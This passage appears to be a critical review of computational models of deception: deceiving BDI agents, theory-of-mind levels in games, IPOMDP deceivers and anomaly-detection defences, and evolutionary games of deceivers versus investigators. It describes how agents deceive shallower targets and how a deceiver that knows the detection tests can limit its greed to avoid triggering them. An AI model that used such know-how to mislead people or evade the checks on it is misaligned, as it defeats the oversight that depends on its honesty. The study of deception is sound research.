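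The estimate doesn't depend on the content of the lie either. A deceiver would give itself the same chance of success whether it claimed that the equipment had moved north by road or by air. The figure of 0.256 also isn't a success rate in the usual sense, because with trust at 0.4 a credulous analyst always believes the lie and a sceptical one never does.

The thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 have no empirical basis, and small changes around them can reverse the outcome. With skill and confidence at 0.8, the reckless deceiver lies if trust is 0.40 but tells the truth if it is 0.39. The cautious deceiver never lies, because even complete trust would give an estimate of only 0.64.

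A modeller can justify a threshold by deriving it from payoffs. If a successful lie gains *G* points, a failed one loses *L* and telling the truth earns nothing, lying gains points on average when the chance of success is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). This threshold is 0.25 if *G* is three times *L*, and 0.75 if *L* is three times *G*. The payoffs in the earlier toy example, a gain of 3 and a loss of 5, would give 0.625. This method only works if the deceiver's estimate of its chance of success is a realistic probability, so the modeller would also have to replace the formula that produces the estimate.

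The model also needs a value for trust, which the paper takes as given. This value could be calculated from the source's record, using the rule that Trpin and colleagues used for their magician. A source with three correct reports out of eight would have trust of (3 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.4. One more wrong report would lower trust to 4/11, or about 0.36, and estimated success to 0.23. A reckless deceiver would then switch from lying to telling the truth, and a sceptic who would have rejected the lie would come to believe N. When one report can change the result this much, a modeller should run the simulation over a range of trust values and state where the outcome changes.

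### Distrust without believing the opposite

Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that scepticism can harm the sceptic. Their result depends on the assumption that a distrustful analyst believes the opposite of what they hear. If the analyst suspended judgement instead, they would form no belief about E in either case on the right of the table and would never conclude N. Scepticism would still harm them, but in a different way, because they would learn nothing from an honest answer.

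*Epistemology for Beginners* (Mascaro and Morin, 2015) studies how young children handle false statements. It distinguishes judging a statement false, which lets the listener infer its opposite, from judging it uninformative, which lets the listener infer nothing. Vervet and rhesus monkeys respond less to a caller that has repeatedly misled them, but they may be ignoring the caller rather than treating its calls as false.

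Some children seem to do the opposite of what an untrustworthy informant suggests. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* found that many children learned to avoid the box that a mean informant had marked. However, the experiment could not rule out that they had learned a habit of choosing the other box without thinking about whether the signal was false. There were also only two boxes, so a child who avoided one knew to look in the other, whereas an analyst who rejects "the equipment has moved north" still doesn't know where it is.

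Programmers can model suspended judgement with subjective logic, a method for calculating with uncertain opinions. It divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In the version described by *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026), distrust of a source adds to the listener's uncertainty about what the source says. Suppose the analyst's trust in the source is 0.4, the remaining 0.6 is distrust, and the source firmly denies E. The analyst's opinion of E is then 0 belief, 0.4 disbelief and 0.6 uncertainty. The analyst leans slightly towards the truth and has no reason to conclude N.

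The modeller still has to choose the formula carefully. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) discusses a simpler formula that makes a listener completely disbelieve whatever a source firmly denies, however little the listener trusts that source. It rejects that result because allowing for a source's unreliability should generally increase uncertainty.

Another alternative is to ask why the source might be wrong. Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019), in *Deception in evidential reasoning*, use a probability model that separates honest mistakes from deliberate lies. In their example, honest sources are right 95% of the time, while dishonest ones know the truth and always lie. Suppose that E was as likely as not beforehand, and that a trust level of 0.4 means a 40% chance that the source is honest. A denial of E is then true with probability 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, so the sceptic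 would be right to lean towards the opposite, though not to be certain of it. But if dishonest sources merely guessed, the probability would be 0.38 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68, and the sceptic should lean towards believing the denial. A single number for trust cannot distinguish these cases. (When an analyst should read a report in reverse is a question for the section on intelligence analysis.)

Pilditch and colleagues also tested how people reason about possible deception. They told 180 participants that there was a 10% chance that a suspect was a mob hitman, and a 10% chance that two inspectors on the case were working for the mob and would always lie. When both inspectors said that the suspect was not the hitman, the probability that they were lying should have fallen to about 1%, because they had reported what was already likely. Participants' estimates rose instead. When the inspectors contradicted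 each other, they could not both be lying, but participants still put the probability that they were at about 25% on average. So people can be too suspicious, like the sceptical analyst, but the experiment doesn't show that they assume the opposite of what a suspect source says.

### Other deceiving agents

Earlier deceivers had some abilities that the 2019 agents lack. Mouth of Truth, a program by De Rosis and colleagues, holds its beliefs as probabilities and considers how plausible its message is and how well informed it will seem. *The Great Deceivers* (Dias, Aylett and colleagues, 2013) describes how the program can mislead someone about one fact by lying about a related one. To make the listener doubt that it rained, for example, it can say that the ground outside is dry.

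This is the same indirect method as in the northern attack, but Mouth of Truth would rate an implausible lie as less likely to succeed. However, it assumes that the listener shares its beliefs and reasoning rules. In the decoy version of the northern attack, where the deceiver knows that E is true but doesn't accept "if E, then N", Mouth of Truth would wrongly predict that the analyst wouldn't accept the rule either. Sarkadi and colleagues avoid this by storing the analyst's beliefs separately from the deceiver's.

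Panisson and colleagues (2018), including Sarkadi, had already programmed a car dealer that could lie, bullshit or deceive a buyer. According to Sarkadi and colleagues, this dealer acts with complete certainty and doesn't simulate the buyer's reasoning to find the best answer. In the 2019 paper, a dealer knows that a car is unsafe, and a buyer will buy it if it is safe. With trust, skill and confidence all at 0.8, the estimated success is 0.512. A reckless dealer lies, and even a sceptical buyer believes the lie because their trust is above 0.75. A cautious dealer would tell the truth and lose the sale. The later model therefore gives the dealer a reason not to lie, but this reason depends on the formula and thresholds criticised above.

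Dias and colleagues built a deceiver with two levels of theory of mind for a version of the party game Werewolf. One of five players is secretly the werewolf, and each round the players accuse one another and eliminate a suspect. A werewolf with one level of theory of mind considers what the villagers believe and tries to turn their suspicion on one another. With two levels, it also considers what the villagers think it believes, so it accuses players whom others already suspect to make the villagers think it shares their suspicions.

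The werewolf with one level of theory of mind lost all ten of its games, while the one with two levels won two out of ten and lasted 0.6 rounds longer on average. Ten games each are too few to establish a difference in the chance of winning. Sixty people also watched a video of one version or the other, and rated the werewolf with two levels as more intelligent and better at deceiving. But each video showed that version's best game, so the ratings are weak evidence about typical play. The extra level also takes more computation. In a group of three, each agent needs six models of other minds for two levels, 14 for three and 30 for four. The villagers in these games had only one level, so the experiment doesn't show whether the second level would help against players who reason as deeply as the werewolf.

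## Modelling targets that suspect deception and deceive in return

The analyst in Sarkadi and colleagues' model either believes a source's answer or reverses it, but never considers why the source gave it. An analyst who does consider this can detect a lie even when no photograph contradicts it. The same reasoning can also lead the analyst to reject a true report, so the modeller has to decide how far the reasoning should go.

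### Orders of theory of mind

Verbrugge (2013), in *Logic in the Lab*, places a zero order, reasoning about facts alone, below the nested orders described earlier. For example, suppose the analyst must send the reserves north or south. Both sides know that the bridging equipment goes wherever the attack will come. The enemy controls the source and is about to attack in the south.

| Order | Agent | Reasoning | Result |
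|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyst | The source has usually been right | Sends the reserves wherever the source says the equipment is |
| 1 | Source | The analyst goes where I say | Says "north", and the reserves go north |
| 2 | Analyst | The source expects me to believe it and wants my reserves in the wrong place | Hears "north" and sends the reserves south |
| 3 | Source | The analyst will do the opposite of what I say | Truthfully says "south", and the reserves go north |

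Each agent outwits an opponent exactly one order below it, but not necessarily anyone else. If the second-order analyst meets an honest source who says "south", the analyst sends the reserves north and they miss the attack. A fourth-order analyst would anticipate the third-order source's deception and send the reserves wherever the source said, just as the zero-order analyst does. When there are only two choices, an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an analyst is naive or very sophisticated.

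### Where the nesting stops

Game theorists often assume that all players are rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know it, and so on without end. A program can't build an endless series of models, so game theorists look for an equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. If attacks in the north and south were equally likely beforehand, in equilibrium the analyst would learn nothing from the source's reports and would ignore them. Finding the equilibrium is little help in predicting what a particular analyst will do.

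People can reason at the second order, but Verbrugge notes that both children and adults find it difficult in games. According to *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017), people don't spontaneously use higher orders of reasoning, but they used them much more often in a negotiation game when they unknowingly played against a second-order program. In *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*, Top, de Weerd and colleagues let one player announce a move before both players chose. Players could earn more by keeping their word, but they mostly lied, and they usually reasoned no deeper than the second order.

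Modellers therefore cap the depth of reasoning and usually have each agent assume that its opponent reasons one order less deeply. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) explain in *ℵ-IPOMDP* that an agent can't correctly model one that reasons more deeply than itself, because it would have to model itself from the other's point of view. More computing power doesn't remove this limit.

### What each extra order gains

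*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) measures the value of each order of theory of mind in four competitive games, including rock–paper–scissors. A zero-order agent whose opponent has mostly played paper expects more paper and plays scissors. A first-order agent that has mostly played paper itself expects the opponent to respond with scissors, and plays rock. A second-order agent whose opponent has mostly played paper reasons that the opponent expects scissors and will play rock, so it plays paper.

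The agents don't know how deeply their opponents reason. Each agent therefore keeps a confidence between 0 and 1 in the predictions of each order above zero, and updates it after every game:

after a correct prediction: new confidence = λ + (1 − λ) × old confidence

after a wrong prediction: new confidence = (1 − λ) × old confidence

Here λ is the agent's learning speed. If λ is 0.6, a confidence of 0.9 rises to 0.96 after a correct prediction and falls to 0.36 after a wrong one. An agent becomes more confident in a higher order only when the lower orders have predicted wrongly, which makes it less likely to overestimate its opponent. An analyst who followed this rule would be slow to start second-guessing an honest source.

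De Weerd and colleagues ran 500 series of 20 games of rock–paper–scissors for each pair of learning speeds. They also tested a bidding game in which each player has tokens worth 1 to 5, both play one token per round, and the higher token wins. Scores in this game range from −1 to 1.

| Match | Rock–paper–scissors | Bidding game |
|---|---|---|
| First order against zero order | First order wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.1 | First order wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
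| Second order against first | Second order wins by slightly less | Second order wins, with a score about 0.13 lower than in the match above |
| Third order against second | Third order has a small advantage and sometimes loses | Third order scores above 0.1 only against opponents that don't learn |
| Fourth order against third | The faster learner wins | Neither has an advantage |

Rock–paper–scissors has only three moves, so agents that reason at higher orders soon run out of different predictions. To check whether this explained the weak third-order results, de Weerd and colleagues added a five-move version, but third-order agents still had only a small advantage. In another version, each move had two equally good replies, which made opponents harder to predict, and theory of mind helped less.

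The results suggest that a modeller gets most of the benefit from the first two orders, and that even these help little against a source whose behaviour has no pattern. They don't show how well a second-order analyst would detect lies, because these agents predict moves rather than judge statements.

### Tracking the world and the other agent together

An analyst who doubts a source is uncertain about both where the equipment is and what the source is trying to do. A partially observable decision process models uncertainty about the world, such as the equipment's location. The agent can't see the true state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities with each observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected total of immediate and later rewards. An interactive partially observable decision process (IPOMDP) covers both kinds of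 uncertainty by having the agent assign probabilities to combinations of a state of the world and a model of the other agent, including what the other agent wants and believes.

Suppose the equipment is equally likely to be north or south, and there is a 30% chance that the source is a deceiver who always says "north". Otherwise the source is honest and accurate.

| Equipment | Source | Before the report | After the source says "north" |
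|---|---|---|---|
| North | Honest | 35% | 54% |
| South | Honest | 35% | 0% |
| North | Deceiver | 15% | 23% |
| South | Deceiver | 15% | 23% |

The report raises the probability that the equipment is in the north from 50% to 77%, but it also raises the probability that the source is a deceiver from 30% to 46%. If a photograph then shows the equipment in the south, only the bottom row remains possible, so the analyst knows that the source is a deceiver.

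### Exploiting a shallower target

This calculation can expose a deceiver only if the analyst has considered that kind of deceiver, because updating only shifts probability between the models on the analyst's list. Suppose the analyst assumes that every source is either reliable, and right 90% of the time, or a guesser, and right 50% of the time. A deceiver who knows this sends ten true reports about minor matters. If the analyst began with equal odds, they are now 99.7% sure that the source is reliable. The deceiver then lies about three major attacks. The analyst still puts the probability that the source is reliable at 74%, because ten correct reports out of 13 fit a reliable source better than a guesser.

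Alon and colleagues demonstrate this weakness in a bargaining game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. They number depth from −1, the level of an agent that reacts without modelling anyone. A level 0 agent models others as level −1, and a level 1 agent models others as level 0. (These levels don't correspond exactly to de Weerd's orders.)

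The level 0 receiver expects either a sender that makes random offers or one of two self-interested senders, which start with offers near zero. Refusing low offers makes a self-interested sender raise them but doesn't affect a random sender, so the receiver should accept anything from a random one. The level 1 sender exploits this by opening with a fairly high offer. The receiver concludes that the sender is random and keeps accepting when the offers drop sharply. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the smallest profit it would accept.

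The 2026 paper defines deception by four conditions. The deceiver must do at least as well as it would by any other policy. The target must think a false account of the deceiver at least as likely as the true one, and must choose worse than it would have if it had seen through the bluff. The deceiver must also reason more deeply than the target. This last condition is too strict for a general definition, because people can deceive others who reason just as deeply if they know something the others don't. The paper also counts it as deception when a level 0 receiver refuses low offers from a level −1 sender. Most people would call that hard bargaining, and the sender has no model of the receiver that could be wrong.

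### Noticing that no model fits

A target that can't work out the deception may still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues compare this to ants that can't recognise a disguised parasite by its looks but could notice that it eats instead of working. Their preprint, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, gives the target two tests to apply to every model on its list.

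The first test asks whether the other agent's behaviour is typical of the model. If its moves don't depend on what happened earlier, the target compares how often each move occurred with how often the model predicts it:

|observed frequency − predicted frequency| ≤ δ × predicted frequency

A random sender, for example, makes each of the 11 possible offers about 9% of the time. If moves depend on earlier ones, the target uses the model to simulate many sequences and compresses them with gzip, a file-compression program. A sender that repeats one offer too often produces a sequence that compresses more than a typical one.

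The second test simulates the total reward the target should have earned against each model, and checks whether its actual total falls between two percentiles of the simulated totals. A deceiver that knows about the first test may be able to imitate typical behaviour, but it usually gains by leaving the target with less than expected, which this test can detect. The test also reacts to rewards that are too high, unless the modeller turns that off.

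The two tests can detect the source who lied about three attacks. Suppose a correct minor report is worth 1 point to the analyst, a correct major one is worth 10, and the analyst rejects any model under which a result this extreme has less than a 5% chance.

| | Reliable source | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 13 reports correct | 13% chance of this few, so it fits | 4.6% chance of this many, so it doesn't fit |
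| 10 of 40 points earned | 0.1% chance of this little, so it doesn't fit | 13% chance of this little, so it fits |

Each model fails one test, so the analyst rejects both and knows that this is some other kind of source. The analyst can do this without knowing what the source wants or how the trick works.

Once every model has failed, the target stops acting on its beliefs about the other agent. In the bargaining game, it refuses all further offers, a policy known as a grim trigger. Refusing hurts both players, and Alon and colleagues intend it as a threat. Their deceiver knows exactly how the tests work, so it can limit its greed to avoid setting them off. A deceiver that didn't know about the threat would have no reason to hold back.

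### Results and false alarms

With the tests in place, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and pay the receiver more. The sender that demanded the larger profit took part only when the tests were lenient.

A more equal split doesn't necessarily leave the receiver better off. Against the sender that demanded less, some settings hardly affected the receiver's earnings, but others cut them by more than half compared with playing without the tests. The preprint acknowledges that the outcome may be fairer but less lucrative. An analyst who cares about stopping attacks should therefore look at their own side's results, because a lower ratio could simply mean that both sides did badly.

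Strict settings also led the receiver to refuse offers from senders that really were random. Such a sender sometimes makes an unusual run of offers, and it can't correct its behaviour after a refusal. The rule that a rejected model never returns makes this worse. If a genuine sender had a 2% chance of failing in each round, independently of the others, it would have about a 22% chance of failing at some point in 12 rounds. The receiver would then refuse its offers for the rest of the game.

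No setting worked best against every sender, and the target can't tune its settings against a deceiver it can't model. The preprint suggests replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of fit, so that the target could respond more mildly to weak evidence. It also notes that a mismatch may come from an error in the target's model rather than from deception. For example, an analyst whose figure of 90% for reliable sources was too high would wrongly suspect many sources of deception.

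Deeper reasoning can cause false alarms too. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, suggest that a deep theory of mind helps an agent see through bluffs but also leads it to find intentions in random or harmless behaviour. In the bargaining game, such a receiver might mistake a random sender for a clever one pretending to be random.

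### Deceiving the deceiver

A target that sees through a bluff can keep quiet and profit from it, as the preprint's second game shows. One player knows which of two payoff tables applies, and the other has to guess it from the informed player's moves. The tables list the informed player's gains, which equal the guesser's losses. Neither player sees any scores until all 12 rounds are over.

| Informed player's move | Guesser picks left | Guesser picks middle | Guesser picks right |
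|---|---|---|---|
| Top, table 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom, table 1 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Top, table 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom, table 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose table 1 applies. An informed player that doesn't model the guesser prefers top, which gains 2 on average if the guesser chooses at random, while bottom gains only 2/3. A level 0 guesser sees top, infers table 1 and picks the middle, so nobody gains. A level 1 informed player instead plays bottom, as if table 2 applied. The guesser wrongly infers table 2 and picks left, which would be safe in table 2 but loses 4 points in table 1.

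A level 2 guesser recognises the bluff and picks right, gaining 2 points a round. The level 1 player can't model a level 2 guesser, so it attributes the unexpected choices to random error and keeps bluffing. Similarly, an analyst who has detected the source's lie could send a few conspicuous trucks north and keep the reserves in the south. As long as the source thinks the lie is working, the enemy has no reason to change its plan.

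The anomaly test can also protect the original deceiver. When the level 1 player notices that the guesser fits none of its models, it switches to the move with the best worst case. In this game that is the honest move, top, which can't lose anything, while bottom can lose 2. The guesser's best reply is the middle, and both players end up with zero.

In other settings, suspicion makes communication less useful. *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* studies a buyer whose choices reveal to a seller what it wants. A buyer with a deep enough theory of mind pretends to want the wrong item, so that the seller will charge less for the right one. Suspicious sellers learn to reinterpret the buyer's choices, and savvy buyers make their choices reveal less. Both the deception and the suspicion came from agents seeking rewards while modelling the other side, without anyone programming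 them to lie or to doubt.

### Whether deception drives deeper reasoning

If each side gains by thinking one step further than the other, deception might push whole societies towards deeper theories of mind. In *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, Sarkadi tested this with the Evolutionary Deception Game, in which deceivers compete with investigators. Investigators needed a theory of mind one level above the deceivers' to dominate them, and this produced a cycle in which each side dominated in turn. Higher levels affected deceivers and investigators differently, and the winning strategies also depended on population size and how agents learned from one another.

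The result matches the reserves example, where a second-order analyst defeats a first-order source. But the two sides need not keep adding orders of reasoning indefinitely. In de Weerd and colleagues' bidding game, third-order agents seldom scored above 0.1 against second-order ones, so a penalty of 0.15 for the extra order would usually cancel the gain. An analyst facing a third-order source would also do as well by returning to simple trust as by moving up to the fourth order.

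The strength of the pressure also depends on how much power the modeller gives deceivers. In the evolutionary model from *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), a successful deceiver can make its opponent expect any action, even one that nobody in the population ever takes. According to the paper, higher types would probably have a smaller advantage if deception were less powerful. An evolutionary model should therefore include deceivers that can tell only plausible lies.

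### Arguing over rival stories

Besides judging the source's reports and moves, the target can question the source and argue back. In the handbook edited by Castagna and colleagues, Federico Castagna describes a game in which two players take turns attacking each other's arguments. The player who opens with a claim wins by defending it until the other has no legal move left. Players may also suppose that an opponent's premises are true, without accepting them, to show that they lead to problems. In Castagna's example, a suspect explains a payment of $20 million as an inheritance from an aunt who died a month ago. The prosecutor supposes this is true, then produces documents showing that she died three years ago. The suspect says it was a different relative, but no official record of her seems to exist.

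An analyst could question the source in the same way. The source says the equipment went north on Monday. The analyst works out that it would then have crossed a certain bridge on Tuesday, but finds no convoy in the bridge's log. The source replies that it went by rail, and the analyst checks the railway's records. The source has to add a new claim after each check, while the analyst's rival story, that the equipment never left, explains the missing records without any new claims. A program can represent each story as a set of statements and count those supported only by the speaker's word.

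A deceiver who knows which records the analyst holds can build a story around them, so a false story may survive questioning. The analyst can respond by bluffing about the evidence, for example by claiming to have a railway log. A source who invented a train journey may then change the story to fit a log that doesn't exist. An honest source with a poor memory might do the same, so the model should include some honest sources who make mistakes.

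## Scaling up to populations

The earlier toy calculation, in which lying is worthwhile as long as analysts catch fewer than 37.5% of lies, treats the share of lies caught as fixed. In a real population, that share rises with the number of people who check reports, which depends in turn on how many lies there are. Evolutionary simulations let lying and checking change together.

### How strategies spread

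In an evolutionary simulation, each agent follows a strategy, such as "always lie" or "check every report", and earns points when it meets other agents. The program then picks an agent, compares its points with those of another, and may make it copy the other's strategy. One common rule is:

chance of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead/K))

The lead is how many more points the other agent has, and K sets how much chance affects copying. If K is 0.1, an agent has a 73% chance of copying another that is 0.1 points ahead and a 27% chance of copying one that is 0.1 points behind. Agents also occasionally switch to a random strategy (modellers call this mutation), so a strategy that has died out can return. None of this requires births or deaths. Sources might imitate successful colleagues, or an agency might drop its worst earners and recruit people like its best ones.

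Like the toy calculation, this method leaves out what the agents believe, so the modeller has to decide in advance how well lies work and set the payoffs accordingly. (*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* makes the depth of an agent's reasoning part of its strategy.) The method also assumes that agents can see each other's payoffs, although a successful deceiver has good reason to hide its own.

### Deception in a public goods game

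*The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) treats shared knowledge as a public good. Its simulation draws five agents at a time from a population of 100. Each can share true information, which is modelled as putting 1 point into a pot. The pot triples, and all five split it equally. If everyone contributes, each gains 2 points. If one agent keeps its point, it gains 2.4 while the others gain 1.4 each, so every agent has an incentive to free-ride.

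Defectors openly contribute nothing. Deceivers also contribute nothing but pretend they have, and so escape the punishment for defecting. Loners stay out of the game and receive a guaranteed 0.3 points. Their presence allows honest agents to recover, because staying out is better than playing when nobody contributes, and a few contributors can then do well among themselves.

The honest strategies differ in how they contribute to policing. Plain contributors pay a small tax for it and leave the policing itself to others. After the game, peer punishers pay for each defector they punish. Pool punishers pay a fixed 0.7 points into a fund before the game, whether or not anyone defects. Investigators, which the paper calls interrogators, look for deceivers and punish them.

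The cost of deceiving has two parts:

mental effort = agents to convince × (1 − trust) × (1 − skill)

leakage = investigators × (1 − skill) × penalty

Suppose a population of 100 has 30 defectors, 20 loners and 50 agents who contribute or claim to, including ten investigators. Trust is the share of the population that isn't openly defecting, which here is 0.7. Skill is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.8. The effort is 50 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.5 and the leakage is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4, for a total of 11.5. A deceiver meets only four of the other 99 agents in a game, so it loses 4/99 of that total, or about 0.46 points. It saves a contribution of 1 point, so it comes out ahead by deceiving.

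Sarkadi and colleagues ran each of six set-ups 1,000 times at each of two strengths of imitation, starting with a population of defectors. These are the average shares of honest agents and free-riders, with loners making up the rest:

| Set-up | Policing | Honest / free-riding, weaker imitation | Honest / free-riding, strongest imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No deceivers | Peer punishers and pool punishers | 99.8% / 0.1% | 99.9% / 0.0% |
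| 2. Deceivers added | The same | 19.3% / 61.8% | 19.5% / 61.8% |
| 3. Deceivers | Pool punishers and investigators | 18.7% / 59.2% | 18.7% / 59.4% |
| 4. Deceivers | Peer punishers and investigators | 20.2% / 60.1% | 20.3% / 59.9% |
| 5. Deceivers | Agents who investigate and pool-punish | 13.9% / 60.1% | 13.4% / 60.2% |
| 6. Deceivers | Agents who investigate and peer-punish | 27.8% / 49.3% | 77.0% / 15.9% |

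Under weaker imitation, peer punishers made up 99.8% of the population before deceivers arrived and 13.3% afterwards. They were so vulnerable because the cost formula gives the first deceiver a cost of zero when nearly everyone is a peer punisher. Nobody defects openly, so trust is complete and deceiving takes no effort, and there are no investigators, so there is no leakage. The first deceiver therefore saves a whole contribution. As deceivers replace punishers, open defection becomes safe again, and defectors rose to 32.4% of the population, slightly more than the deceivers.

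Separate punishers and investigators did little better, because neither group can do the other's job. The paper's formulas imply that defecting leaves an agent worse off than contributing only if there are at least 36 punishers. When trust is complete, deceiving leaves an agent worse off than contributing only if there are at least 62 investigators. The two groups together would take up 98 of the 100 agents, whereas 62 agents who did both jobs would be enough.

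Agents that combined investigation with pool punishment failed in set-up 5 because pool punishment takes a fixed number of points from them, however few offenders there are. If 99 of these agents meet one deceiver, each loses at least 1.7 points per game and the deceiver loses only 1.6. Agents that investigate and peer-punish lose little more than their contribution when there are few offenders, so they can persist.

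Even they restored honesty only under the strongest imitation, and their share varied widely between runs (standard deviation 28 percentage points). The imitation strength was 1,000 in the weaker setting and infinite in the stronger one. If the simulation used the copying rule above, with the strength in place of 1/K, an agent at the weaker setting would already have a more than 99.9% chance of copying another that was 0.01 points ahead. The remaining difference seems unlikely to have raised honesty from 28% to 77%, so a modeller should try more strengths before relying on this result.

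Other parameters also affected the results. When deceivers had perfect skill, the formula set the cost of deceiving to zero, and deception won even in set-up 6. A higher tax on plain contributors strengthened the combined police in set-up 6, but in set-up 2 it helped deceivers, who didn't pay it. A higher penalty reduced deception wherever there were investigators, but in set-up 5 it had to rise from 0.8 to over 800 before it started to promote honesty.

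Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that decentralised regulation can protect shared knowledge from deception where centralised regulation fails. However, pool punishers, who fund the central police, made up almost none of the population even in set-up 1, where no one deceived. Sarkadi and colleagues had also removed the original model's punishment of people who contribute but don't pay for policing. The results are therefore stronger evidence about this way of funding central police than about central police in general.

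### The Deceiver's Game

Sarkadi and Lewis (2024), in *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, modelled the evolution of lies, bullshit and deception with a simpler game that can be solved by hand. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, use a version with only deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators. Fooling a truth-teller is worth 0.5 points, checking costs an investigator 0.25, and the cost of deceiving varies. When deceiving costs 0.4, the payoffs to the agent on the left are:

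| | Against a deceiver | Against a truth-teller | Against an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15 |
| Truth-teller | −0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Investigator | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0 |

The payoffs measure one agent's lead over the other. A truth-teller who meets an investigator gets 0.25 points only because the investigator loses that much by checking an honest statement. An investigator beats a deceiver if it loses fewer points by checking than the deceiver loses by deceiving.

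If deceiving costs less than 0.25, deceivers beat both other strategies and take over. If it costs more than 0.5, truth-tellers beat both. Between those values, deceivers beat truth-tellers, truth-tellers beat investigators and investigators beat deceivers, as in rock–paper–scissors. When one strategy becomes common, the strategy that beats it spreads and the common one declines.

The cycle turns around a balance point at which all three strategies earn the same on average:

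deceivers = checking cost / benefit = 0.25 / 0.5 = 50%

truth-tellers = (deceiving cost − checking cost) / benefit = 0.15 / 0.5 = 30%

investigators = (benefit − deceiving cost) / benefit = 0.1 / 0.5 = 20%

With these shares, a deceiver expects to gain 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 points from truth-tellers and lose 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 to investigators.

The share of deceivers doesn't depend on the cost of deceiving. Raising that cost from 0.3 to 0.45 leaves deceivers at 50%, while truth-tellers rise from 10% to 40% and investigators fall from 40% to 10%. Deception becomes less rewarding, so fewer agents need to check for it. Lowering the cost of checking does reduce deception. If the cost of checking were 0.1 and the cost of deceiving were 0.4, there would be 20% deceivers, 60% truth-tellers and 20% investigators. In this model, an army that wants fewer deceptive sources should make reports easier to verify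 rather than make lies harder to compose, unless it can push the cost of deceiving above 0.5.

The game also has an "exposure penalty", meant to represent what a deceiver suffers when an investigator finds it out. As the paper writes the formula, it does the opposite in the cycling range:

deceiver's payoff against an investigator = (1 − penalty) × (checking cost − deceiving cost)

When deceiving costs 0.4, the deceiver loses 0.15 points with no penalty, 0.09 with a penalty of 0.4 and 0.03 with a penalty of 0.8. A penalty of 0.4 moves the balance point to about 57% deceivers, 20% truth-tellers and 23% investigators. The formula reduces the deceiver's payoff only when deceiving costs less than checking, and in that case deceivers win anyway.

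In Song and colleagues' simulations, a higher penalty moved the cycle towards deceivers and investigators. They concluded that exposure penalties alone don't stabilise truth-telling. However, the formula would produce that shift regardless of how real penalties work. A modeller could instead subtract a fixed amount from the deceiver's payoff and add it to the investigator's. An amount of 0.1 would lower deceivers to about 42% and raise truth-tellers to the same level.

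The use of relative payoffs matters even more. According to Song and colleagues, Sarkadi and Lewis found that deception is stable only if agents care about doing better than others, and not if they care only about their own payoffs. The game is therefore a better model of sources competing for a handler's favour than of colleagues who share an aim.

### Fixed truth-tellers and fixed investigators

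Song and colleagues studied the effect of adding AI agents that never change strategy. They set the cost of deceiving at 0.4, without a penalty, and placed 900 agents in three kinds of network. On a square lattice, each agent has four neighbours. In a scale-free network, most agents have few contacts and a few have very many. In a fully connected population, every agent meets every other agent.

Fixed truth-tellers increased deception among the other agents, because they gave deceivers victims who never learned. Fixed investigators increased truth-telling. The largest effects were:

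| Network | Fixed truth-tellers at the peak | Deceivers at the peak | Fixed investigators at the peak | Other truth-tellers at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Fully connected | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |

The paper concludes that more fixed agents are not always better, since the effects decline beyond these peaks. The payoff matrix casts doubt on that conclusion for the fully connected population. Once fixed investigators make up more than 20% of it, truth-tellers always earn more than deceivers. Deceivers should then die out, and since truth-tellers also beat investigators, every agent that can change strategy should end up telling the truth. Similarly, once fixed truth-tellers exceed 30%, all the other agents should become deceivers.

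The paper describes its percentages as shares of the agents that can change. But 80% and 70% are exactly what remains of the whole population after subtracting 20% fixed investigators or 30% fixed truth-tellers. The figures therefore look like shares of the whole population, and the decline beyond the peak would only mean that fewer agents were left to change. An agency would be wrong to read the decline as a warning against hiring more investigators, at least in a population where everyone meets.

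Arithmetic alone can't explain the pattern in scale-free networks, because the effect fell after the first peak and then rose to a second, weaker one when about 29% or 30% of agents were fixed. The first peak is hard to use in practice. It involves only nine of the 900 agents (1%), placed at random, so much may depend on whether any of them land in the best-connected positions. Agents in this model also add up their points over all their contacts, so the best-connected agents score highest and others copy them. Dividing points by the number of contacts could change the result.

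There is better support for the finding that investigators help and passive truth-tellers don't, because it follows from the payoffs and appeared in all three networks. But it assumes that investigators never make mistakes. Human judges disbelieve only 47% of lies, and a fixed investigator with the same detection rate would leave many deceivers unpunished.

### Deceit that spreads because it is costly

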